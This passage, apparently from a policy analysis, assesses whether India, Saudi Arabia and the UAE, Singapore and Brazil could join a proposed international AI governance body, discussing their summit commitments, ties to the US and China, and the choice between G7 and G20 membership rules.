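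**India** has signed summit texts alongside both the United States and China, and it hosted the New Delhi summit. It joined Pax Silica and remains in BRICS with China and Russia. India is unlikely to accept a long period as an observer. It applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, and China, itself a latecomer there, has been the main opponent of its admission ever since. If China entered an AI body first, and new members needed everyone's consent, China could block India there too. India should therefore join before China or together with it, or the body should admit members by majority vote.

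**Saudi Arabia and the UAE** are separate applicants with different interests. Saudi Arabia belongs to the G20, unlike the UAE. Both want to host very large data centres with American chips, and both do a lot of business with China. A verified limit on computing power would need their cooperation, because developers could otherwise move their training there. Neither is a democracy, but both supported the Seoul ministers' statement alongside the G7 countries, and Canada invited both to the 2025 G7 summit. If the founders admitted the UAE but rejected China for being undemocratic, Chinese officials would not believe that was the real reason.

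**Singapore** is small but has been close to the G7's work on AI. Its leaders signed the Seoul Declaration, and its institute was in the testing network from the start. It has good relations with both the United States and China, and in 2025 it brought together researchers from both countries to agree on priorities for safety research. It would be a sensible place for a shared testing laboratory or a secretariat. But it is not in the G20, so a body limited to G20 members would exclude it.

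**Brazil** plays a much smaller part in chips, models and data centres. Its claim to a seat rests on its influence among other developing countries and on the more than 200 million people there whom the rules will affect. It signed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul ministers' statement, and as chair of the BRICS in 2025 it backed a text that put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Brazil would probably have little interest in observing a G7 body, but it might want a vote in a body under the G20, especially if the work included help for countries that cannot yet test models themselves.
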